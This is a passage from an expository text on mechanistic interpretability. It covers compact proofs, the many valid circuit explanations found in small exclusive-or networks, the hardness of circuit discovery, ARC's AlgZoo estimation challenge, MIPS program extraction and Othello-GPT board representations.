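A tight bound proved from an explanation is strong evidence for it, but a bound of zero may only mean that the proof was poor. Wu and colleagues are careful about this with the coset explanation, which leaves some weights unspecified. Their proof assumes the worst about all of those weights, perhaps more than necessary. Proofs also don't show that an explanation is the only correct one, since a different explanation might yield an equally good bound.

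The idea also applies to modular addition. Yip and colleagues, whose result Wu and colleagues summarise, noticed that averaging over units that measure in many directions, as in the pizza procedure, amounts to numerical integration. This let them bound the hidden layer's error in linear time without treating the layer as a black box. Their result filled the main gap in the original explanation almost two years after that paper appeared.

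According to Gross and colleagues, the main obstacle to short proofs is structureless error that compounds. A trained network's weights never match the idealised ones exactly, and the differences usually have no evident pattern. Suppose that each of 512 units contributes an error of up to 0.01 to a score. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.2. But a proof can't assume that they cancel. It has to either check the errors one by one, which makes it long, or allow for a worst-case total of about 5, which is far more than a margin of 2.4. With more layers, the allowance for one layer's error carries into the next and grows there. A network can therefore follow a simple algorithm very closely and still have no short proof of its accuracy, because the remaining error, however small, has no short description. Surprise accounting, a proposal from the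 study of small recurrent networks, would instead count this unexplained part in bits.

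## Small networks that compute exclusive-or

The two teams that disagreed about permutation networks had each tested only a few of the many possible explanations. If a network is small enough, researchers can test all of them. Méloux and colleagues did this for networks that compute exclusive-or, the function that returns true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found that a single network had tens of thousands of explanations that fit perfectly.

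### Two formulas in one network

There are several ways to write exclusive-or in terms of simpler logical steps. Two of them are:

- **Not both:** (x or y) and not (x and y)
- **One alone:** (x and not y) or (y and not x)

"Not both" and "One alone" are two algorithms for computing the exclusive-or of inputs x and y. They always give the same answer but take different steps to reach it. "Not both" checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are. "One alone" checks whether x is the only true input and whether y is.

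A network built by hand shows how both can fit. It has three units in its first hidden layer and two in its second. With 1 for true and 0 for false, they compute:

n = ReLU(1 − x − y), q = ReLU(x + y − 1), r = ReLU(x)

u = ReLU(r − n − q), v = ReLU(1 − n − q − r)

The output is u + v, and anything above 0.5 counts as true.

| x, y | n (neither) | q (both) | r (copy of x) | u (only x) | v (only y) | Output |
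|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "not both" formula fits the first hidden layer, with n and q as its two variables (n is reversed, since it is 0 when at least one input is true). For example, the output on the input (1, 1) is 0. If we copy in the value of q from (1, 0), both conditions of the formula hold (at least one input is true, and they are not both true), so the answer should change to true. In the network, u and the output both become 1. The formula and the network also agree for all eight combinations of zeros and ones in this layer.

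"One alone" fits the second hidden layer equally well, with u and v as its variables. If we copy u from (1, 0) while the network runs on (1, 1), the formula predicts true and the output is again 1. The formula and the network agree on all four combinations, so both formulas have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. The three rival ways of adding three digits passed their test only because the experimenter could intervene on mixtures of units. Here each variable corresponds to one unit, so forbidding interventions on mixtures would not rule out either formula.

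The formulas arguably don't conflict in this network, because it carries out one and then the other, and a full description would mention both. But a researcher who has found only one has a perfect score and no sign that anything is missing.

### Starting from circuits or from algorithms

The tests above started with an algorithm and then looked for where the network implements it. Researchers can instead isolate a circuit first and then work out which formula it computes. On this network, the formula they find depends on which circuit they happen to isolate.

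Deleting r and u leaves seven of the network's 13 connections. Now v = ReLU(1 − n − q), which computes exclusive-or by itself, so the circuit is right on all four inputs. Only the "not both" description fits this circuit, because nothing in it distinguishes (1, 0) from (0, 1).

Suppose instead that we keep every unit and delete only the connections from n to u and from q to v. The outputs are still right, and every unit keeps its old value on every input. This time "one alone" still passes, but "not both" fails. On (1, 0), changing n to 1 should make the answer false, but u no longer depends on n, so the output stays at 1.

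Isolating the smaller circuit, which has seven connections, changes what v computes. On (1, 0), v is 0 in the full network and 1 in the isolated circuit, so the circuit produces the right output in a different way from the full network. The larger circuit, with 11 connections, matches all the internal values. The more compact circuit is therefore the less faithful one, although both pass a test that checks only outputs.

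The result also depends on which parts a researcher can delete. If they can delete only whole units, the 11-connection circuit isn't a candidate. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) says that researchers studying circuits in language models also have to decide what the smallest parts are, and that they can find several distinct circuits for the same behaviour depending on how they carry out the analysis.

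### Counting every explanation

Méloux and colleagues applied both strategies to trained networks and enumerated every candidate. In one network for exclusive-or, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, giving about 45,500 circuit-interpretation pairs in total.

The number of possible interpretations grows quickly because activations are numbers, and someone has to decide which numbers count as true. A unit that computes x + y has the values 0, 1 and 2. If everything above 0 counts as true, the unit computes "or"; if only 2 does, it computes "and". Counting the low values as true instead turns these into "neither" and "not both". The descriptions of later units can often be adjusted to match, since a unit that receives "neither" can equally be described as receiving the opposite of "at least one". A few such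 choices at each of several units can produce hundreds of interpretations.

Starting from algorithms, the researchers tested only two candidate formulas and found 159 perfect minimal mappings in total. A mapping is minimal if no smaller part of it would have been enough. More than one algorithm fitted the network perfectly, and a single algorithm could be located in several places.

Some of this variety is trivial. Two circuits may differ only by one connection that does not affect any output, and two interpretations may differ only in whether they label a unit's high value true or false. The number of explanations a person would consider really different must be much smaller than 45,500, but the two formulas show that there is more than one.

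The number of explanations also grows with the width of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden width from 2 to 5, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the algorithm-first strategy. Wider networks have more redundant components and many more subsets of connections to consider. In a network with two inputs, two hidden layers and one output, increasing the width from 2 to 5 raises the number of connections from 10 to 40, and the number of subsets from about a thousand to about a trillion.

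Training a network on several tasks at once instead reduced the number of explanations. Presumably, when the same units have to produce several outputs, fewer parts of the network can be removed or reinterpreted without consequences. Large language models are far wider than these networks and are trained on far more tasks, so the two effects would oppose each other, and we can't tell from this experiment which would be larger.

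The researchers also found many circuits in a network that classifies images of handwritten digits, so non-uniqueness is evidently not limited to logic gates. The network was too large to search completely, so they enumerated circuits only in its last layers and found 3,209. Each of these gives a circuit for the whole network if the earlier layers are left intact, so the whole network has at least that many.

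### Mappings that do the work themselves

All these counts used restricted mappings. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues, by which unrestricted mappings can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network, rests on five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as finite strings of text can.
2. No layer ever gives two different inputs the same activations.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some set of activations would lead the rest of the network to give that answer.
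4. The algorithm's steps can be laid out along the network's layers in the right order, with one unit per variable and at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

In the proof, the mapping computes the algorithm's variable, so the network need not have computed it. Because every layer gives different inputs different activations, a flexible enough mapping can recover the input from the activations, compute the variable's value on that input, and store it in a separate coordinate. After the experimenter changes that value, the mapping must convert it back into activations from which the remaining layers produce the answer the algorithm requires. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist.

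The second condition can fail. In the network built by hand, u and v are both 0 on the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). No mapping, however flexible, could recover "at least one input is true" from that layer, because the statement is false for (0, 0) and true for (1, 1). Losing information can therefore rule out some algorithms. Sutter and colleagues argue that large models discard little information. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely keeps all inputs distinct, if the limited precision of computer arithmetic is ignored. They concede that the third condition may fail in theory, though it seems to hold in practice.

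Their experiments on a small network show what the theorem means in practice. The network takes four items and computes whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two results agree. The last step is exclusive-or with the answer reversed. With linear mappings, the algorithm that computes both equalities fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse, which seems to show where the network stores the two results. With flexible mappings, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so this difference between layers disappeared. Flexible mappings reached more than 80% even on an untrained network.

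The theorem proves that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the mapping in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting. When they tested their language-model mappings on sentences with names absent from the mapping's training data, accuracy was low. Testing a mapping on new kinds of input can therefore help distinguish a real correspondence from a manufactured one. This test may not be enough on its own, because the same mappings did work on new sentences with familiar names, even for models with random weights.

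Another remedy is to count the mapping as part of the explanation. The mapping that gave a near-perfect fit throughout the training of one language model was itself an eight-layer neural network. A one-line algorithm that needs such a complex mapping isn't compact in any useful sense. But it is hard to decide how much complexity a given level of accuracy should justify. Researchers debated the same question about probes some years earlier and, according to Sutter and colleagues, never resolved it.

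### The difficulty of finding a circuit

Even if researchers agreed on what counts as a good circuit, they might be unable to find one. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) treated the search as a mathematical problem in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. In one version, the task is to find a circuit of at most k units that produces the same output as the full network on a single given input. The difficulty comes entirely from the size limit, because without it the whole network would be a valid answer.

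They proved that many versions of this problem are NP-hard. An efficient method for solving every case would also yield efficient methods for thousands of well-known problems in scheduling, routing and logic, and almost all computer scientists believe that no such methods exist. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, whereas trying every subset of units takes twice as long with each additional unit. Versions that require a circuit to match the network on all possible inputs can be harder still, since even checking a proposed answer may be infeasible. The problem remains hard for networks with few layers. For many versions, finding a circuit that is only approximately as small as possible is also hard.

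If NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, as is widely believed, these worst-case results rule out any method guaranteed to work quickly on every network. They do not show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. The hard cases in such proofs are typically networks built to encode a difficult puzzle in their weights, and there is no obvious reason why training would produce them. It is somewhat encouraging that programs for solving logic puzzles routinely handle industrial problems with very many variables, even though the general problem is NP-hard. Nanda and colleagues explained modular addition without searching all subsets of units, because they could use the waves in the embedding to decide where to look.

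Adolfi and colleagues reply that researchers know too little about which networks occur in practice to assume that they are easy, and that existing search methods often disagree with each other or return unfaithful circuits. They also showed that many versions of the problem remain hard even for a method that is allowed to fail on a small number of cases. But that number is small relative to all possible networks, and trained networks are a tiny and unusual fraction of those. Disagreements between methods would be expected if the problem were hard in practice, but poor methods would produce them too. On balance, the results are a good reason not to expect a method that finds circuits in every network, but they are weak evidence about any specific network.

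The same analysis identifies more modest goals that are feasible. One is to find a circuit that works on a given input and has at least one unit it can't do without. Suppose we put the units in any order and remove them one by one. The full network gives the right output, and we may assume that an empty one does not, so at some point removing a single unit must break it. We can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 tests for a million units. The circuit just before the break works and depends on the unit removed next. It may still contain a great many unnecessary units, so this method doesn't guarantee a compact circuit.

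### Whether uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic standard, on which an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful, as long as it lets people predict and manipulate the network. Both formulas meet this standard in the network built by hand. Someone can make the answer on (1, 0) false by setting q to 1, based on the "not both" formula, or by setting u to 0, based on the "one alone" formula. Adolfi and colleagues similarly distinguish kinds of circuit by their uses. A circuit that suffices in isolation is good for making predictions, while one for steering the network has to contain units whose replacement changes the output.

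This response is most convincing when the tests cover every possible input. Exclusive-or has only four inputs, so two explanations that are right on all of them have no other input to disagree on. With a language model, researchers can only test a sample of inputs, and explanations that agree on the sample may predict different behaviour elsewhere. Which explanation is right matters a great deal if the purpose is to find out whether a model would behave badly in a situation nobody has tried.

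A second response is to tighten the criteria so that fewer explanations qualify. The examples above suggest several ways, such as requiring a circuit's units to behave as they do in the full network, limiting the mapping, or testing it on unfamiliar inputs. Another is to stop counting trivial variants separately. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for two interpretations to be equivalent, based on how similar the models' internal representations are. Grouping equivalent interpretations could reduce a count like 45,500 to far fewer distinct explanations, though not necessarily to one.

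In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far is odd. This is exclusive-or applied repeatedly. They then tested every set of hidden units with interchange interventions to find the smallest set that carries the answer, so the results do not depend on a search method. All 30 networks were 100% accurate, but when the interventions had to succeed 90% of the time, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

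He and colleagues also worked out a lower bound on the number of interventions needed to establish such a claim. If D is the average information each intervention provides for distinguishing the actual network from the most similar one for which the claim is false, and α is the tolerated risk of error, at least log(1/α)/D interventions are needed on average. With a 5% risk and D = 0.01, that is about 300. If D is zero, no number of interventions can establish the claim. For claims about circuit size, D shrinks with the square of the gap between the best set's success rate and the required one, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed. They certified similar claims in language models. This work gives claims about mechanisms much stronger support, but it addresses a different question from the one Méloux and colleagues asked. The claim that some set of three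 units carries the answer can be true of several sets at once, and it does not specify what algorithm those units take part in.

Networks this small may exaggerate the problem. There are only 16 possible functions from two true-or-false inputs to one true-or-false output, so even a circuit that behaved at random would have a one-in-16 chance of computing exclusive-or. A richer task imposes many more constraints, so far fewer circuits should satisfy them by luck. The lower counts in networks with several tasks support this view, but the digit classifier is evidence against it, because it has 3,209 circuits even though it has to get many different images right. A small network trained on a single task also doesn't need to use its units efficiently, so it may contain more redundancy for its size than a large model whose units are heavily used. The counts from exclusive-or networks therefore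 can't simply be extrapolated to larger ones. But in larger networks too, a perfect score on the standard tests is compatible with several explanations, so researchers who want to claim that an explanation is unique have to look for rivals.

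## Small recurrent networks that find the second-largest number

Researchers can test an explanation of exclusive-or on every possible input, but they cannot do this for networks that take real numbers as input, even small ones. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks, as a test for anyone trying to understand neural networks fully. The networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, but did not succeed.

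The networks that ARC has studied longest read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. For the sequence 3, 1, 5, 2 the right answer is the first position. These networks are recurrent and use the same weights each time they read a number. All hidden units start at zero. When the network reads a number x, it replaces the list h of their values with

new h = ReLU(A h + b x)

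where A holds the weights between the hidden units and b holds the weights from the input. After the last number, a third set of weights C turns h into a score for each position, and the highest score is the answer. With d hidden units and n numbers there are d² + d + nd weights. ARC describes three of these networks in detail, and measures their accuracy on numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero:

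| Hidden units | Numbers in the sequence | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% |

### Ten parameters

With only two numbers x and y, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC found weights by hand that solve this case perfectly. After the network has read both numbers, its two hidden units hold

p = ReLU(y − x) and q = ReLU(x − y).

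The first position scores p − q and the second scores q − p. If y is larger, p is positive and q is zero, so the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but the weights have different sizes. Some of the difference is irrelevant, because one can multiply everything that enters a unit by a positive number and divide everything that leaves it by the same number without changing any output. ARC used this freedom to make the input weights exactly 1 and −1. If x is positive, the units then hold

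p = ReLU(y − ax) and q = ReLU(cx − y)

where a is at most 1 and c is at least 1. A ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero, so the plane of all pairs (x, y) splits into regions in which the difference between the two scores is a simple linear formula. When y is below ax, only q is active and the network correctly picks the second position. When y is above cx, only p is active and it correctly picks the first.

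Mistakes can occur only in the middle region, where both units are active. Suppose a = 0.8, c = 1.2 and the output weights treat the two units alike. For x = 1, the network compares y − 0.8 with 1.2 − y, which are equal exactly when y = 1. Both weights differ from those in the hand-built network, but the two deviations cancel. In general, the answer is right throughout this region if x and y have coefficients of equal size in the formula for the difference between the scores. Negative values of x give three more regions that work in the same way, for a total of six, including two middle regions.

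In the trained network, the two coefficients agree to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2^11) in both middle regions. This mismatch tilts the network's decision boundary by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each region, for a total of 1/2,048. Every direction in the plane is equally likely, so the predicted error rate is this total divided by 2π, or about 1 in 13,000. The measured error rate is very close to this.

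### Estimates as explanations

ARC calls such a prediction a mechanistic estimate, meaning an estimate of a network's accuracy deduced from its weights rather than from running it on samples. ARC also takes the unusual position that explaining a trained network means producing such an estimate, and that a description in words is useful only as far as it leads to one.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how mechanistic estimation differs from sampling, using the example of a network that outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Suppose the network takes 20 bits, so it has about a million possible inputs, and a crude first analysis suggests an average output of 0. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator may count only the hundred inputs it has checked, which gives an average of about 0.0001, until there is a structural reason to expect the other inputs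 to behave the same way. Unlike the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues, a mechanistic estimate doesn't have to guarantee anything, so it can rely on the assumption that small errors mostly cancel.

One of the two ways ARC judges these estimates is to compare their squared error with that of random sampling using the same amount of compute. For the network with ten parameters, a handful of operations gave an estimate that would have taken tens of thousands of random samples to match.

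The other is surprise accounting, which measures coincidence in bits. An event with a probability of 1 in 2^k carries k bits of surprise, so ten heads in a row carry ten bits. The total for an explanation is the surprise of the facts it relies on, plus whatever surprise remains in the network's accuracy once the explanation is given. For the ten-parameter network almost nothing remains, because the calculation was nearly exact. The facts it relies on contribute about 40 bits:

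- 14 bits for the signs of all ten weights and for whether each of the four weights in A is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions.
- 22 bits for the near-equality of the coefficients in the two middle regions, at 11 bits each.

How good a 40-bit explanation is depends on how selective training was. If only one in 2^40 settings of the weights would do as well as the trained ones, training supplied 40 bits of optimisation, and the explanation accounts for every coincidence. ARC calls this full understanding. It considers a match between the two figures plausible here because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal, but it did not measure the amount of optimisation. The length of the explanation also depends on how it is written. The four comparisons in the outer regions follow from the sizes of the weights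 in A, as the formulas for p and q show, so a shorter version might need only 36 bits. Both lengths are well below the 320 bits that ten weights occupy at the usual 32 bits each.

### Thirty-two parameters

Checking regions one by one is practical when there are six, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. Sixteen units over ten steps have 2^160 patterns of active and inactive units, although many of these can't occur. The surprise in a list of checks that long would far exceed the number of bits in the weights, so ARC would not count the list as understanding even if a computer could complete it. ARC already considered such a list inadequate for the network with four units and three numbers.

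Symmetries can shorten the list of regions to check. In the hand-built network for two numbers, reversing the signs of both inputs swaps p and q and reverses the scores, so checking the three regions with positive x also shows what happens in the other three. A trained network has such symmetries only approximately, so relying on one reduces computation and bits of surprise but adds some error to the estimate.

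ARC used several approximate symmetries of the 32-parameter network to produce two estimates of its accuracy, one of which takes less compute than the other. The estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it says this is less clear than in the first case. It also used the analysis to build an improved network by hand that is right 99.99% of the time. The trained network makes about 150 times as many mistakes, so knowing how to build the better one would not be enough to explain the trained one.

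### Four hundred and thirty-two parameters

For the network with 16 units and ten numbers, ARC looked for features in the activity of the hidden units instead. After rescaling, a few units turned out to depend almost entirely on the input and on each other, with weights close to 1, 0 or −1. To a good approximation, they follow these rules, in which the values on the right are those from the previous step:

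- Unit 2 = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4)
- Unit 4 = ReLU(x − unit 2 − unit 4)
- Unit 7 = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4 − x)
- Unit 6 = ReLU(unit 2 − x)
- Unit 1 = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4 + unit 6 − unit 7 − x)

Together, units 2 and 4 keep track of the running maximum, the largest number so far (or zero, if every number has been negative). Unit 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. If the sequence begins 3, 1, 5, 2, the rules give the following values:

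| Latest number | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Unit 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unit 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Unit 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Unit 7 holds the difference between the running maximum and the latest number, which is 5 − 2 = 3 at the end of the sequence. Unit 6 holds the same difference, but leaves the second-to-last number out of the maximum. Without the 5, the largest number is 3, so unit 6 holds 3 − 2 = 1. Unit 1 leaves out the third-to-last number instead. Leaving out a number is useful because it lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the maximum then falls to the second-largest.

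ARC extended this idea to a hand-built network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. Its account of the trained network is much less complete. It covers five of the 16 units, and most of the other 11 have dense connections that don't reduce to simple rules. ARC also could not match most of the trained network's units to any of the hand-built network's 22 hidden units. The rules above are approximations, and ARC has not worked out how their errors accumulate, which matters more for the units that depend on several others. As a result, there is no adequate estimate of the 95.3%.

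ARC therefore posed the challenge of finding a method that estimates this network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Because a single estimate could be right by luck, the method has to do well on average over many versions of the network with noise added to the weights. ARC says success on most of the larger networks in the collection would be a major research breakthrough.

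### Attempts by readers

Two readers took up the challenge in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found that the signals entering units 1, 6, 7 and 8 from the hidden units are almost entirely a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. This weighted sum explained 99.2% of the variance overall, though about 95% in some subsets. The finding fits well with ARC's rules, because a leave-one-out maximum always equals one of those two numbers, and which one depends on when the largest arrived. The reader had not looked at the other units and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

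The other reader, Keane, set all inputs except the two largest to zero, and accuracy rose to 100%. The network's mistakes therefore seem to come from interference by the other eight numbers. Keane also found that removing almost any unit greatly reduces accuracy, so there is probably no small circuit to isolate. In Keane's account, the hidden units' joint activity follows a spiral as the sequence continues, and the output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position. A shift in the activity, about a quarter of the size, depends on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest.

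Someone replied to ask whether Keane could turn this argument into a mechanistic estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then showed that the pattern of active and inactive units is quite stable after a large input, so the remaining steps can be multiplied into a single matrix. This requires a different matrix for each of the 90 ordered pairs of positions. It also describes the case with two non-zero inputs, where the network makes no mistakes, whereas an estimate of the 95.3% figure has to account for the other eight inputs. Keane was unsure whether this satisfied the request.

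Nobody appears to have since published a method that meets the challenge. When ARC announced a contest on a related problem in mid-2026, it still said that estimating the behaviour of trained networks from their weights was challenging, even for tiny models.

### Whether the standard is too strict

Nobody understands the trained network, although its task is simple. An ordinary program can solve the task by remembering the two largest numbers so far and their positions. The hand-built recurrent network also gets close to a perfect solution, and its method takes a few sentences to describe, even though it has 726 weights, more than the trained network.

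But even if a task has a short solution, the trained network may not contain it. The trained recurrent network has fewer hidden units than the hand-built one and makes almost five times as many mistakes, so it cannot simply be a noisy copy. The same problem arose in 2023, when the researcher Stephen Casper challenged others to find the function he had trained a small transformer to compute. The solvers reported in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* that they understood how the network labels its inputs, and argued that it had never learned the intended function.

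ARC's standard is stricter when more computation is allowed. The hand-built network is 99% accurate, and using that figure to estimate the trained network's accuracy gives an error of 3.7 percentage points. Testing about 33 random inputs does equally well on average, so an explanation that does no better leaves out a lot. With 10,000 samples, the typical error falls to 0.2 points. Matching that requires an account of the network's own mistakes, including the combined effect of many small weights with no evident pattern. Someone who only wants to know which method a network uses doesn't need that much detail. The original account of modular addition was based on interventions and included no estimate deduced from the weights, yet people learned a great deal about the network from it.

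The mistakes matter to ARC because it eventually wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, which may be far too rare to show up in samples. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing one would take about 10^18 samples, but someone who knew this structure could estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million samples and multiply them. An explanation that covers only the network's usual behaviour would be little help in making such estimates.

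An incorrect explanation can meet the standard by correctly estimating one number. Someone could even measure the accuracy by sampling and present the result as an explanation. ARC noticed this problem and now requires an explanation to support good estimates for randomly chosen questions from a large family. This makes it harder for an unfaithful explanation to pass, but the test still differs from an interchange intervention, which compares individual steps.

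### The matching-sampling conjecture

The challenge is based on a general conjecture that ARC calls the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, every network has an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than its list of weights, that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as random sampling with the same compute. In a second version, an algorithm running alongside training can find such an explanation in about the time training takes.

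The argument for the conjecture is that large deviations from a simple estimate do not happen by chance. Suppose a rough analysis of a network with 100 input bits gives an estimated average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If many parts of the network reuse the same inputs, the resulting correlations may account for the deviation, and an explanation can include them. Or only ten of the bits may matter, and the estimator can then run all 1,024 combinations. ARC thinks there is always a reason of this kind, though it has no proof and no formal definition of "mechanistic".

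The conjecture does not require an explanation to be compact. The explanation may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, because an algorithm would process it. ARC expects most networks to contain structure too complex for people to understand fully, and *AlgZoo* describes ARC's approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". If ARC is right, the 11 unexplained units may have a faithful explanation that is too complex to be useful to a human reader.

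So far the evidence for the conjecture comes mainly from random networks. In 2025 ARC reported a method that competes with sampling on wide feed-forward networks with random weights. It expects random recurrent networks to be much harder, because reusing the same weights at every step lets complicated structure arise by chance. As for trained networks, one ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity in 2026, said that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of finding structure and using it in an estimate. He added that continued failure on simple examples would be a huge red flag.

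ARC's methods break down as the number of layers grows, even for random networks, and its contest invites others to improve on them. In *Predicting a network without running*, a blog post about the contest, jamesrahenry reported that careful random sampling was still the best approach in the first phase, which used networks with 32 layers. The second phase uses wider networks with 16 layers, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives 17 October 2026 as the closing date.

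### Extracting programs automatically

An earlier project had more success turning recurrent networks into something a person can read. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, presented MIPS, a fully automatic method for converting a trained network into a short Python program. They tried it on 62 tasks, such as adding binary numbers or summing the last few numbers in a list, and it produced a perfectly accurate program for 32.

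MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs the task without errors. It then examines the values of the hidden units over many inputs. If the task involves only bits or whole numbers, these values often form tight clusters, and MIPS assigns a string of bits or a list of whole numbers to each cluster. This turns the network's update rule into a table, and MIPS then tries to find a short formula that reproduces the table.

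For binary addition, the hidden units' values formed four clusters, one for each combination of the current sum bit and the carry bit. The resulting program adds the two digits and the carry at each position, as a person would on paper. MIPS tries all 24 ways of matching the clusters to the pairs of bits and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. This search becomes impractical as the number of clusters grows, since 16 clusters have about 21 trillion possible assignments.

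The choice of coordinates greatly affected how readable the programs were. For one network that sums the last five numbers, a direct conversion produced a program full of arbitrary constants such as 198 and 483. When MIPS first transformed the hidden units' values into a simpler equivalent form, the program just stored the last five numbers and added them. Both programs describe the same network, so the arbitrary constants came from how the network happened to encode its memory.

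The 32 successes don't conflict with ARC's difficulties, because Michaud and colleagues worked under much more favourable conditions. They kept only tasks on which some network reached 100% accuracy, so there were no mistakes to explain, and they used the smallest network they could find for each task. MIPS also assumes that a network has a finite number of states, which isn't true of the networks in *AlgZoo*, because they read real numbers and store maxima that can take any value. MIPS failed even on some tasks with whole-number inputs, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, because the networks stored the information in continuous variables. It also failed to extract a program for the running maximum, which units 2 and 4 of the 432-parameter network compute with two simple rules.

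The 30 networks on which the method failed may still contain compact algorithms. In some cases the clusters were slightly too noisy and the table had a few wrong entries, so the automatic search found no formula, although Michaud and colleagues say a person could work it out from the same table.

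## A transformer trained on Othello moves

MIPS works on the smallest network that can solve a task, while Othello-GPT is closer to the opposite extreme. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this transformer, which has about 25 million weights, to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game whose rules fit on a page.

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an 8 × 8 board. Black moves first, and the players take turns placing a disc on an empty square. The new disc must enclose at least one straight or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and all the enclosed discs then change colour. A program of a few dozen lines can list the legal moves at any point by replaying the game. After each move, it checks outwards from the new disc in all eight directions and flips the enclosed discs. It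 then runs the same check from every empty square to find where the next player can move.

As with finding the second-largest number, a short program exists, but the network doesn't necessarily run it. For example, the network occasionally outputs an illegal move, which the program never does.

### The board in the network's activity

Othello-GPT has eight layers and represents each move by 512 numbers, which the layers update in turn. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input is the list of squares played so far, which doesn't show the board or specify that C4 is next to B4.

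The network's top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. The network seemed to store the board in a non-linear form, which would have been a problem for methods that look for features as directions.

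In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes had failed because the discs were labelled by colour. The network plays both sides, and it codes each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A disc is black if exactly one of the statements "it is mine" and "White is to move" is true. This is an exclusive-or, which no weighted sum can compute, so a linear probe can't recover the colour from those two facts. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were 99% accurate by layer 4 and 99.6% at best. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) also found the board layout in seven language models they trained on Othello, and found that the models had learned similar board features.

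A probe can read information that the network never uses, so both teams also edited the network's internal representation of the board. In each of 1,000 positions, they changed one square, for instance from "yours" to "mine", which changed the legal moves. If N moves are legal on the edited board, the network's N highest-scoring moves should be exactly those, and every wrong inclusion or omission counts as an error. Measured against the edited boards, the network averaged 2.72 errors without the edit. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their non-linear probe reported the new board, and repeated this in the later layers so that information about the old board could not return. This reduced the average to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction for the square in every layer and got 0.10. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game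 could reach.

This is good causal evidence for a coarse two-step algorithm, in which the network works out the board from the moves and then the legal moves from the board. But this algorithm doesn't explain everything, because from about the middle of the game the network sometimes gets all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it gets the whole board right. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler shortcuts suffice when few squares are empty. Editing the network's representation of the board still changes its predictions late in the game, so it probably computes legal moves in more than one way.

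### A bag of heuristics

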